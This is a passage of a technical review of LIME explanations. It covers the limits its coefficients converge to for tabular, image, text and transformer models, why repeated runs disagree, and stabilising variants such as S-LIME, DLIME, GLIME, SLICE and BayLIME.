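| Inside the rectangle | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| In line with it in column 1 only | 0 | 0.22 | −0.11 |
| In line with it in neither column | 0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The instance in the middle row can be at the far end of the table from the rectangle. The model is flat all around it, yet column 1's coefficient is almost two thirds of its value for an instance inside the rectangle. LIME's distance counts only how many columns fall outside the instance's ranges, so it treats a rectangle three ranges away in column 2 the same as one in the adjacent range.

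Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on a function with a single bump and found the same pattern. For two instances far from the bump but in line with it, the coefficient of the shared column stayed high. Smooth models built from bell-shaped bumps produce similar artefacts. The coefficient of 0.22 correctly describes an average effect, because keeping column 1 where it is makes a random sample more likely to land in the rectangle. But it poorly explains why the prediction for this instance is 0.

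They expect the artefacts to be less visible in tables with many columns, where instances rarely line up with a rectangle. But this depends on how many columns the rule uses. If a tree uses only two columns out of ten, the other eight drop out of the averages, and the wider default kernel brings the two coefficients even closer together, at 0.27 inside the rectangle and 0.24 in line with it. They also suggest using a distance based on more than the masks, which should weaken the artefacts, but a distance of this kind made a feature disappear in the 2020 analysis.

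### Without ranges

Most of these problems come from the ranges, which users can turn off. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that, with the ranges off, LIME's coefficients for a linear model converge to the model's own as the number of samples grows. The ridge penalty does not change this limit. The theorem assumes that LIME centres its samples on the instance, which is not the package's default, but a linear surrogate can match a linear black box exactly wherever the samples are. With the ranges off, there is also no cancellation, and instances in the same range no longer have to share an explanation.

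Real black boxes are rarely linear, so ranges can fit them better than a slope does. In Patel's experiment with the random forest, the surrogate's median R² was 0.545 without ranges and about 0.62 with them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because using ranges also changes how LIME draws and weights its samples. A better fit also doesn't rule out cancellation, since R² measures fit over the whole neighbourhood, not the coefficient of any one column.

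### What the theorem covers

The theorem requires numeric columns with enough data to form all the ranges, a black box with bounded outputs, such as probabilities, and an instance within the range of the training data. The theorem therefore does not cover a patient older than everyone in the training set, although the package would still produce an explanation.

The theorem also states how many samples are enough, but the number is far too large to be useful. For ten columns, four ranges, the default kernel width and outputs between −1 and 1, it guarantees a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the limit with about 3 × 10²⁰ samples. At a width of 0.5, the number rises to about 7 × 10⁴⁰. Garreau and von Luxburg acknowledge that the guarantee is weak for narrow kernels and find it hard to use for widths below 1 in tables with more than ten columns.

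Their simulations are better evidence that the formula describes LIME in ordinary use. For linear models with 10 and 20 columns, the coefficients averaged over 100 runs, each with only 5,000 samples, matched the predicted ones. The predictions also held for small decision trees and for models built from bell-shaped functions.

A formula for the limit is harder to derive for more complex models. *Regional Explanations* announces work on functions made of connected linear pieces, which include many neural networks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives an approximate limit for a small text classifier that uses attention, the mechanism behind today's language models.

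## What LIME's coefficients converge to on images and text

LIME doesn't divide images or text into value ranges, so it avoids the artefacts those ranges cause in tables. As with tables, the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, and the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. The limit differs from the one for tables because LIME flips a coin to decide whether to hide each superpixel in an image, and deletes a random number of words from a text.

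### The average effect of a superpixel

LIME weights a perturbed image by the cosine distance between its mask and the original's mask, which is all ones. If s of the d superpixels are hidden, the mask has d − s ones. Its dot product with the all-ones mask is d − s, and the two masks have lengths √(d − s) and √d. The distance is therefore

D = 1 − (d − s)/(√(d − s) × √d) = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

This is why an image's weight depends only on how many superpixels are hidden.

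The exact limit coefficient of a superpixel also involves the average outputs for all the other superpixels, which makes it hard to read. Garreau and Mardaoui show that it becomes simple when the kernel is very wide:

β_j = 2 × (E[f given superpixel j is on] − E[f])

Since each superpixel is on in half the samples, this equals the average output with the superpixel on minus the average with it off. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this difference is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure a voter's power. It is the average effect of adding one member to a random group of the others, with every possible group equally likely.

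The default kernel width of 0.25 is already close to this limit. With 60 superpixels, random sampling keeps 30 on average, and weighting the samples raises this only to about 31. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) compared LIME's regression with the Banzhaf value for 10 to 25 parts and found almost no difference, though it used a somewhat wider kernel than the package's default for images. LIME's coefficient for a superpixel therefore describes the superpixel's effect when about half of the image is missing.

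Shapley values give equal total weight to every number of visible superpixels, from almost none to almost all. LIME shows or hides each superpixel with equal probability, so about half are visible in most samples. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) observes that the Shapley formula gives each such sample the least weight, and proposes sampling across the whole range instead.

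### A shape split across superpixels

Garreau and Mardaoui tested the formula on a model simple enough to understand without LIME. The model outputs 1 if every pixel in a fixed shape is brighter than some threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the image contains the shape and LIME blacks out hidden superpixels.

If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, the model outputs 1 exactly when that superpixel is on. That superpixel's coefficient is then 1 and all the others are 0, whatever the kernel width.

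If the shape extends over p superpixels, all p must be on for the output to be 1. When one of them is on, the other p − 1 are also on with probability 1/2^(p−1), and when it is off, the output is always 0. With a wide kernel, each of the p superpixels therefore gets a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1), and all other superpixels get 0. In experiments on handwritten digits, with five runs of 1,000 samples each, LIME's coefficients matched these predictions.

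A superpixel's coefficient does not depend on how much of the shape it contains. If one superpixel contains 99% of the shape and another contains a single pixel of it, both get a coefficient of 0.5. This is reasonable, since hiding either one switches the detector off.

How quickly the coefficients shrink is more troubling. With five superpixels, each gets 0.06 and together they get 0.31, although hiding all five lowers the output from 1 to 0. The surrogate predicts only 0.19 for the original image. With ten, the whole shape is visible in one sample out of 1,024, so a default run of 1,000 samples may contain no example of it apart from the original. The coefficients should fall more slowly for a real network, which usually tolerates some missing parts. Still, a finer segmentation can make an object look unimportant when the network depends on it.

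### Linear models and integrated gradients

For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value ξ_u by a number λ_u and adds up the results, the limit coefficient of superpixel j is

β_j = Σ λ_u × (ξ_u − replacement value of u), summed over the pixels u in the superpixel

Switching the superpixel on changes the output by exactly this amount, whether the other superpixels are on or off. The surrogate therefore fits perfectly, and the kernel width has no effect.

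If the replacement colour is black, a superpixel that is already black gets a coefficient of zero even if its pixels have large λ values. The package's default replacement, the superpixel's average colour, can distort the explanation more. The differences between the pixels and their average sum to zero, so a superpixel whose pixels all have the same λ always gets a coefficient of zero. For example, every coefficient would be zero for a model that measured only the total brightness of a picture.

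Deep networks are not linear, but many are smooth, so the gradient at a point gives a linear approximation of the network near that point. Garreau and Mardaoui averaged the gradient over 20 points on a straight path between the original image and the fully replaced one, and used these averages as the λ values in the formula above. The gradient at the original image alone would be a poor choice because LIME's samples lie far from that image, and the gradient there can be close to zero when the network is very confident.

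The result for each superpixel is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. This method, which Sundararajan and colleagues published in 2017, multiplies each pixel's change from a reference image by the average gradient along the path between the two images. If the approximation is good, LIME and integrated gradients should pick out the same superpixels, even though they work quite differently.

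Garreau and Mardaoui used both methods to explain predictions for 1,000 small pictures and 1,000 full-size photographs, then compared the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients under each method. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Network | Images | Layers | Jaccard index, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
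| Simple network | 32 × 32 pixels | 1 | 0.99 |
| Convolutional | 32 × 32 pixels | 4 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional | 32 × 32 pixels | 8 | 0.75 |
| Convolutional | 32 × 32 pixels | 12 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | photographs | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | photographs | 159 | 0.35 |

Two random lists of five out of 60 superpixels would score about 0.05. An index of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels, so the methods agree far more often than chance even on InceptionV3. However, the coefficients were quite different. LIME's own top five can also change from run to run, and the comparison does not report how well two LIME runs agree, so it is hard to know how much of the disagreement comes from the approximation.

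The link between LIME and integrated gradients fails completely for random forests. A forest's gradient, like a single tree's, is zero almost everywhere, so its integrated gradients are all zero. LIME can still find important superpixels, because hiding one may make the output jump. Integrated gradients also require access to the network's gradients, which the user of a black box doesn't have. With access, they take much less computation than LIME, using 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 queries.

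### Words that survive together

Mardaoui and Garreau derived the limit of LIME's coefficients for text in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. The text sampler is equally likely to delete any number of words, so each word of a long text is present in about half the samples. Any two words are both present in about a third of the samples, rather than the quarter expected if words were deleted independently, because a sample that keeps one word has probably lost fewer words than average and is therefore more likely to keep the other.

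This rules out the difference between averages that worked for images. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a review contains "good" and 0 otherwise. Two thirds of the samples with "the" also contain "good", compared with one third of the samples without "the". The difference in average output is therefore 1/3, although "the" has no effect on the output.

The regression corrects for this. With a wide kernel and a long text, the limit coefficient of word j is approximately

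β_j = 3 × (E[f given word j is kept] − the average of E[f given word k is kept] over all words k)

For "good" this gives 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and for "the" it gives 3 × (2/3 − 2/3) = 0.

A word the model ignores can have a nonzero limit coefficient, unlike an unused column in a table. Mardaoui and Garreau could not rule this out, and a small example confirms it. If a text has three distinct words and the model outputs 1 only when the first two are both present, least squares with equal weights gives those two words 1/3 each and the unused third word −1/6. In a text with d distinct words, the same model gives every unused word −1/(d(d − 1)). This is about −0.001 for 30 words, so the problem matters only for very short texts.

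The kernel width can change the sign of a word's coefficient. For one restaurant review, the coefficient of "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width is 0.25, which Mardaoui and Garreau call unsatisfactory in many respects.

### Small decision trees

A decision tree that checks for words is a sum of simpler models, each of which outputs 1 only if certain words are all present. These simpler models resemble the shape detector, with words in place of superpixels. The table shows the coefficient of each required part when the kernel is wide and the text is long. The last column gives the Shapley value, which is 1/p because each of the p parts is equally likely to be the last one added.

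| Parts that must all be present | LIME, image | LIME, text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The coefficients fall more slowly for text because the text sampler produces many nearly complete copies.

One of the trees that Mardaoui and Garreau studied outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". Written as a sum, it is

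food + about × everything − food × about × everything

For a review that contains all three words, the table gives a coefficient of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 for "food" and 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for each of the other two. At the default kernel width, the values are closer to 0.6 and 0.2. Over 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, LIME's coefficients clustered around the predicted values, and the words nearer the root of the tree got more weight. With only 50 samples per run, the coefficients varied widely.

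The explanation correctly identifies the three words and ranks them sensibly. But deleting "food" from this review does not change the prediction, because "about" and "everything" are still there. The coefficient of 0.70 is an average over many shortened reviews, not the effect of deleting the word from the full review.

### Linear text models and the factor of 1.36

Many simple text classifiers represent a document by TF-IDF values, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each value is the word's count in the document multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. In the version Mardaoui and Garreau analyse, the weight of word j is log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1, where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_j is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 999 documents, a word found in all of them has a weight of 1 and a word found in nine has a weight of 5.6. The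 classifier then scales the document's values so that their squares sum to 1.

For a linear model on these values, Mardaoui and Garreau find that

β_j ≈ 1.36 × λ_j × (TF-IDF value of word j in the original text)

Here λ_j is the model's own coefficient for the word. The other words contribute almost nothing to β_j, and the multiplier is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words by how much each contributes to the model's score. In tables, the multiplier differs between columns and can distort the relative sizes of their coefficients.

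The multiplier is above 1 because the final division makes the squares of the values sum to 1, so when LIME deletes some words, the remaining values grow. Mardaoui and Garreau estimate that a word's value averages 1.22 times its original size in samples that keep it, and 1.15 times in samples that also keep another given word. The limit formula combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

These two numbers are approximations based on the average share of the text that LIME deletes. For a long text in which no single word dominates, averaging over all possible shares gives 1.33 and 1.20, and a multiplier of 1.6 when the kernel is very wide. The default kernel lowers the multiplier to about 1.3 because it gives less weight to heavily shortened texts, in which the remaining values grow most. The errors from using the average share and assuming a very wide kernel nearly cancel. This probably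 explains why 1.36 fitted the experiments at the default width so well, which surprised Mardaoui and Garreau. At a width of 0.05, their formula gave values that were too large.

### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which are built around attention. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a list of numbers, called its value vector, and an attention weight. It then averages the value vectors using these weights, which sum to 1.

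*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* derives an approximate limit for LIME's coefficients on a classifier with one attention layer, when LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder. A word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the word's contribution to the output minus the contribution the placeholder would make in the same position. Each contribution is an attention weight times a value vector, passed through the model's final layer.

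Some researchers use attention weights themselves as an explanation, but these weights omit information that the formula includes. A word can have a large attention weight and still not affect the output if the final layer cancels its value vector. Its LIME coefficient then reflects only the removal of the placeholder's contribution. Attention weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a word counts against a class. Under the formula, a word whose contribution resembles the placeholder's gets a coefficient near zero, a weakness shared with using the average colour for images. The formula applies to long documents and one layer, and the approximation errors may grow in deeper networks.

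Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They prove that a transformer without information about word positions cannot compute a sum of separate word scores, except in trivial cases. If a text contains only the word "perfect", the model gives the same output whether the word appears once, twice or ten times, because the attention weights always sum to 1 and the model averages identical vectors. A sum of word scores would grow with each repetition. Real transformers do have position information, but several that the team trained on artificial data following an exact sum still gave almost constant outputs for repeated words.

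The proof concerns texts of every length, but LIME needs a good fit only on altered copies of one text, so the proof does not show that LIME must fail on transformers. If LIME replaces words with a placeholder, the length stays fixed, and an average of word scores is their sum divided by a constant, which a linear surrogate can match exactly. If LIME deletes words instead, the length varies and the objection is stronger.

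Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM that gives each token one score for its effect on its own and another for its importance relative to other tokens. In a film review, "the" had a positive effect on its own but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it. When the team removed up to ten random tokens, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor.

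LIME ranked words well for some transformers but not others. On a deletion test with film reviews, where lower is better, it scored 0.024 for BERT, while SHAP scored 0.026 and the best version of SLALOM scored 0.023. For GPT-2, LIME scored 0.230, far worse than SHAP's 0.042 and SLALOM's 0.050. SHAP is also additive and gives each word a single score, so the additive form alone cannot explain LIME's poor result on GPT-2.

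*LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that masking words gives transformers broken text, which makes the explanations unstable and misleading. It instead uses a language model to write a fluent replacement for each mask. The limit of LIME's coefficients then also depends on that language model, so changing it can change the explanation even if the classifier stays the same.

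## Why repeated runs give different explanations, and how to stabilise them

The limit explanation is what LIME would return with infinitely many samples. A real run draws only a few thousand random samples, so a second run on the same instance with the same settings returns somewhat different coefficients and sometimes different features. An explanation is stable if it changes little from run to run.

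Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical instances. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, call smoothness across similar instances "regularity", but many researchers use "stability" for both this and consistency across repeated runs. Knab and colleagues apply "stability" to changes caused by the sampling, the input or the black box, and note that a user who sees an explanation change may not know which of these caused it.

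Extra samples reduce only the differences between runs, not those between explanations of similar instances. According to *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) found that LIME's explanations of similar instances can be stable for linear models but are not always stable for non-linear ones. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a model that treats two similar patients differently needs a different explanation for each. LIME itself causes some of it, such as the jumps at the edges of value ranges.

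### How random sampling changes a coefficient

In the review "not bad", the word "not" raises the output by 0.7 when "bad" is present and lowers it by 0.1 when "bad" is absent. If half the samples contain "bad" and all have equal weight, the coefficient of "not" is 0.30. If 55% of a run's samples happen to contain "bad", the coefficient is about 0.34, and if 45% do, it is about 0.26.

If the effect of "not" were the same with and without "bad", these differences would vanish, because the surrogate would fit every sample exactly. Variation between runs therefore depends on how badly the surrogate fits as well as on the number of samples. For coin-flip masks with equal weights, the standard deviation of a coefficient across runs is roughly

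2s / √n

where n is the number of samples and s is the typical size of the surrogate's error. In "not bad" the error is 0.2 on each of the four texts, so the standard deviation is 0.04 with 100 samples, 0.013 with 1,000 and 0.004 with 10,000. The variance falls in proportion to 1/n, and halving the standard deviation takes four times as many queries. The limit coefficient of "bad" is zero, so its sign is a matter of chance however many samples LIME draws.

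The formula is accurate only when there are far more samples than parts. With d parts, dividing by √(n − d) is more accurate. For an image with 100 superpixels, this raises the estimated variance by about 11% at 1,000 samples and doubles it at 200. Limiting the surrogate to a few features also adds noise, because the effects of the omitted features become part of its error.

### Samples with almost no weight

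A sample with a weight near zero uses a query but barely affects the fit. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many equally weighted samples a weighted set is equivalent to. The following figures are for the Python package's default samplers and kernels.

| Data | Samples drawn | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|
| Table with 10 columns | 5,000 | about 4,900 |
| Image with 60 superpixels | 1,000 | about 950 |
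| Long text | 5,000 | about 3,300 |

A narrow kernel can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to tiny sample weights, although their formula uses Euclidean distance instead of the package's cosine distance. Under that formula, 1,000 samples of an image with 20 superpixels have an effective sample size of only about 21 at a kernel width of 1, and at a width of 0.25 the ridge penalty outweighs the data.

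Their own experiments suggest that this is not the main problem at the package's defaults. Removing the weights or the penalty made little difference to stability at a width of 5, which gives a half-hidden image with 40 superpixels a weight of about 0.45, close to the 0.50 it gets with the package's defaults.

### The cut-off after K features

A tiny change in a coefficient can replace one feature with another if the explanation shows only the top K. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, demonstrate this with a model that any reader could explain without LIME:

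f = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃

The three inputs are independent, and the outputs contain no noise. Lasso, the selection method in the original LIME paper, should add the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃. With 1,000 samples, it added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs. A two-feature explanation would therefore show a different pair in about one run in five. The model weights x₂ and x₃ almost equally, though, so there is little reason to prefer either.

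Lasso makes such swaps more likely because it chooses the next feature while its coefficients are still far too small. Much of the effect of x₁ is still unexplained when lasso chooses between x₂ and x₃, and this unexplained part acts as noise in the comparison.

In another test, the black box was a formula with five inputs, including two pairs with nearly equal slopes within each pair at the instance. LIME's lists agreed completely across runs except where it had to choose between the two inputs in a pair.

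### Measuring how well runs agree

The most common measure of agreement between runs is the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores order, so Zhou, Hooker and Wang compute it separately for the top feature, the top two and so on. For one patient, the index averaged 0.61 across runs for the top feature and 1.0 for the top two, so the same two features always led the list, but their order varied.

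Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, propose two indices, both scaled from 0 to 100. The variables stability index is the average percentage of features that two runs have in common, so two runs that each select five features and agree on four score 80. The coefficients stability index measures whether the coefficients also agree. For each feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the coefficient in every run that selected the feature, then calculates the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The index is the average of these percentages over the features.

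The second index can miss instability because noisier coefficients have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, those from two runs overlap about 99.4% of the time, however few samples the runs use. The interval formula treats samples with tiny weights as if they supplied full information, which makes the intervals too narrow when the weights are very uneven. This is probably why the index can still detect some unstable settings. The standard deviation of each coefficient over ten runs is easier to interpret.

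Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay, using 20 variables. With a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty, ten runs on one applicant gave very different explanations. They warn that people often run LIME only once and so never discover the problem. Running LIME ten times and computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

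### How unstable LIME is in practice

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran the Python package ten times with 5,000 samples on one patient from each of three medical datasets. The table shows the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between runs.

| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

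At a distance of 58%, two lists of equal length share about 59% of their features. One patient per dataset is too few to show how common such differences are, but they are large enough to matter to a doctor reading the list.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang tested 50 patients per dataset, with 1,000 samples and 20 runs for each. For a random forest trained on 30 measurements of breast tumours, the top five features had an average Jaccard index of 0.80. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 hours), the index was 0.34. The LIME package's default for tables is 5,000 samples, so LIME should be somewhat more stable in ordinary use.

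Some explanations barely change between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on a newsgroup post that a classifier had to label as electronics or cryptography, and the top three words were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". They also ran it 50 times on each of two COMPAS records, to explain a random forest trained to imitate the COMPAS reoffending score. LIME consistently picked the same five features, including race and age.

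They treat this consistency as a reason to trust the COMPAS explanations. It does show that the result is not due to chance in the sampling. But the forest may produce scores similar to those of COMPAS in a different way, so the explanations are only a reason to investigate COMPAS further, as Zhang and colleagues also conclude. The newsgroup result should be treated with similar caution, since "sternlight" and "netcom" look like the names of a contributor and an internet provider, not words about cryptography.

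### Drawing more samples until the order is clear

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but a user does not know in advance how many are enough. S-LIME, which is unrelated to the s-LIME sampler by Gaudel and colleagues, answers this with a hypothesis test. Each time Lasso is about to add a feature, the method compares the two leading candidates by their correlation with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained. If ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two correlations, it accepts the leader only if

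ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z √(2v/n)

v measures how much the lead varies from sample to sample. Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The 2 accounts for noise in both runs, since the test is whether a second run would give the same order.

If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make it significant and starts again with that number. Suppose 1,000 samples give a lead of 0.5 times the square root in the formula. The method then needs 1,000 × (1.645/0.5)², or about 10,800 samples. If two features are exactly tied, no number of samples is enough, so the user has to set a maximum.

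With a maximum of 10,000 samples, the average Jaccard index for the breast tumour data rose from 0.81 to 0.96 for the top four features and from 0.80 to 0.84 for the top five. With a maximum of 100,000, the index for the top five sepsis features rose from 0.34 to 0.99. But ordinary LIME used only 1,000 samples, so the comparison shows that extra samples help, not that the test works better than always drawing the maximum. The test's advantage is that it can stop early when the order of the features is already clear.

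The method stabilises which features appear and in what order. It compares only the top two candidates at each step, so a third candidate that is almost as strong can still cause swaps. The user must also choose the kernel width.

### DLIME's fixed neighbours

DLIME uses training data instead of random samples. It groups the training rows by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. To explain a new instance, it finds the nearest training row and fits a linear model to the rows in that row's cluster. The same instance always gets the same rows, so repeated runs give the same explanation.

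Zafar and Khan report a Jaccard distance of zero for DLIME on every dataset, but any procedure without randomness would achieve this. The quality of the fixed neighbourhood matters more. All three medical datasets had two clusters, so a "local" explanation may be fitted to about half of the patients. The hepatitis data had only 80 complete records with about 20 features each. Splitting the 64 training records between two clusters leaves very little data for estimating the coefficients.

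Zafar and Khan's longer study, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), tested DLIME and several variants on 12 datasets by comparing each explanation's coefficients with those of a logistic regression trained on all the features. DLIME or its tree-based variant matched or beat LIME on nearly all the datasets, though LIME clearly won on one artificial dataset. A logistic regression has the same coefficients everywhere, so this test provides little evidence about black boxes that behave differently in different regions.

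DLIME takes little compute because it needs no perturbed samples, but it needs the training data. Its explanations can also change when someone adds rows to that data or clusters it differently.

### GLIME's change of sampler

GLIME keeps the random samples but stops wasting them. The version called GLIME-Binomial replaces the weighting kernel with a suitable sampler, which Gaudel and colleagues proved is always possible. It keeps each part with probability

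1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

and gives all samples equal weight. At a kernel width of 1, this probability is 0.73. The limit explanation does not change, but for the image with 20 superpixels, 1,000 samples are now worth 1,000 instead of 21.

Tan and colleagues prove how many samples are sufficient for LIME and for GLIME. LIME's bound includes a factor that GLIME's lacks, 2^(8d), where d is the number of parts the input is divided into. For 20 superpixels, this factor is about 10⁴⁸. Both bounds are worst-case guarantees, so their ratio does not show how much faster GLIME is in practice.

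In experiments on 100 photographs, LIME's top 20 superpixels had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 across ten random seeds at a kernel width of 0.25, even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME was stable with 200 to 400. However, at that width GLIME-Binomial's sampling formula hides a superpixel only about once in nine million tries, so a run of 400 samples on an image with 40 superpixels would almost never hide anything. If the experiment followed the formula, GLIME-Binomial was stable because nearly all its samples were copies of the original photograph, which can't be used to work out which parts matter.

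The results at larger kernel widths are more informative. GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME to reach the same stability, but the gap narrowed as the kernel widened. With the package's default kernel, the effective sample sizes above leave little room for improvement on images and more on text, where about a third of the samples are wasted.

GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds small random changes to the image instead of hiding superpixels. It therefore estimates something different from LIME, so comparing their stability does not show which explanation is better.

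### SLICE and superpixels that change sign

On images, the same superpixel can count for a class in one run and against it in the next. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove these reversals in two ways.

SLICE first identifies superpixels whose coefficients have an uncertain sign. It draws one set of perturbed images and resamples it with replacement 10,000 times, fitting a surrogate each time. If a superpixel's coefficients fall on both sides of zero, SLICE drops it from the explanation and leaves it visible in later samples. It then repeats the procedure with the remaining superpixels, for up to ten rounds by default.

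SLICE also blurs hidden superpixels instead of blacking them out. It tries several blur strengths and keeps the one that a linear surrogate fits best. Blurring makes the black box's output vary less, so there is less variation that the surrogate could fail to capture.

Bora and colleagues compared LIME and SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two collections, using two image networks and running each method 20 times. They scored consistency by multiplying a measure of sign agreement by a measure of rank agreement, and SLICE scored far higher than LIME for each combination of collection and network. Blur alone achieved almost the full improvement, while dropping superpixels alone helped less. The rank measure gives about 80% of its weight to the top superpixel, so it is barely affected by agreement on lower-ranked ones.

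Dropping an uncertain superpixel is sensible when its effect is zero, as for "bad" in the two-word example. But with few samples, a superpixel with a small real effect can also look uncertain, and once it is dropped, the reader can't see that it was in doubt. SLICE is also slower than LIME, taking 89 seconds instead of 19 for an explanation of the Inception network and 45 instead of 12 for one of ResNet50.

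SLICE also did better on deletion and insertion tests, though the typical differences were small, mostly 0.01 or less. Those tests hid parts of the image with blur, which may favour SLICE because it also used blur to build its explanations.

### A comparison from 2026

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared many variants of LIME on eight tabular datasets, with a four-layer neural network as the black box. The table shows some of their results for house prices in California. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients from repeated runs, and regularity is the average cosine similarity between the coefficients for an instance and those for its two nearest neighbours.

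| Method | Stability | R² | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.834 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.260 | 0.756 |
| GLIME | 0.999 | 0.465 | 0.869 |
| OptiLIME | 0.987 | 0.298 | 0.864 |

LIME's stability was at least 0.98 on all eight datasets, which seems to contradict the earlier studies. Much of the difference probably comes from the measure, cosine similarity, which depends mainly on the largest coefficients. Two explanations with coefficients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.99, although their top two features have a Jaccard index of only 0.33. A user who reads LIME's output as a ranked list would notice this change, but it barely lowers the cosine similarity.

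On all eight datasets, DLIME was perfectly stable but less regular than LIME, so removing the randomness did not make the explanations of similar instances more alike. OptiLIME, which looks for the most stable kernel width that still gives a good enough fit, was slightly less stable than ordinary LIME on every dataset. The study also includes a method it calls sLIME, but describes it as adjusting the neighbourhood size, so the sLIME scores may not apply to Zhou, Hooker and Wang's test.

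### Fixed seeds and repeatable mistakes

A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, software and settings, LIME draws the same masks and normally returns the same explanation. Fixing the seed makes it easier to check someone else's work, but it doesn't make the coefficients less uncertain, since another seed might put a different feature at the top. A user can show this variation by running LIME with ten or twenty seeds and reporting how much the coefficients differ.

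Visani and colleagues caution that LIME can give the same explanation on every run and still be a poor approximation of the black box. In the California results, for example, LIME's stability was 0.999 but its R² was only 0.297. Similarly, if the averages inside and outside a value range cancel, more samples only bring the coefficient closer to a misleading zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with artificial data whose structure they knew. The first three of eight features divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different set of three features determined the class. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly chose the features that separated the regions instead of the ones that determined the class within that region.

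For one of these points, they then reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth of the default, and LIME found the three local features. The forest had therefore learned them, but the default samples covered too wide an area to show it. Drawing more samples from that wider area would have made LIME choose the other features even more consistently.

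## Bayesian surrogates that put error bars on explanations

Running LIME twenty times shows how much each coefficient varies, but takes twenty times as many queries. Bayesian versions of LIME estimate this variation from a single run by giving each coefficient a probability distribution instead of a single number.

The calculation starts from a prior, a distribution expressing what someone believes about a coefficient before querying the black box. Combining the prior with the samples gives a second distribution, the posterior, which people usually summarise with a credible interval. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the coefficient lies inside its 95% credible interval. An interval from 0.1 to 0.3 means that the part almost certainly counts towards the prediction, while one from −0.1 to 0.3 means that it could count for or against it.

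### Averaging a prior with the samples

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use priors to steady explanations that rest on few samples. If the prior and the surrogate's errors both follow bell curves, the posterior does too. For a single coefficient, its mean is a weighted average:

posterior mean = (λ × prior mean + δ × data estimate) / (λ + δ)

The data estimate is the coefficient that weighted least squares gives without a prior. The weights λ and δ are the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of the prior and the data estimate, respectively. The weight δ grows with the number of samples and with how well the surrogate fits them.

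Suppose the prior mean is 0.2 with a precision of 30, and the samples give an estimate of 0.5 with a precision of 10. The posterior's precision is the sum of the two, 40, and its mean is (30 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5)/40 = 0.275, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.58. With a hundred times as many samples and the same estimate, the data's precision is 1,000, the posterior mean is (30 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.5)/1,030 = 0.49, and the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 0.55.

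With a prior mean of zero, BayLIME's calculation is the same as ridge regression, which the LIME package already uses. BayLIME without prior knowledge was therefore no more consistent than LIME.

### Where priors come from

Zhao and colleagues tried three sources of prior knowledge. One was the average of LIME's explanations for similar instances, and another was a Grad-CAM heatmap averaged over each superpixel. The third was NeuralCleanse, a tool that looks for backdoor triggers, which are small patterns an attacker has trained a network to respond to.

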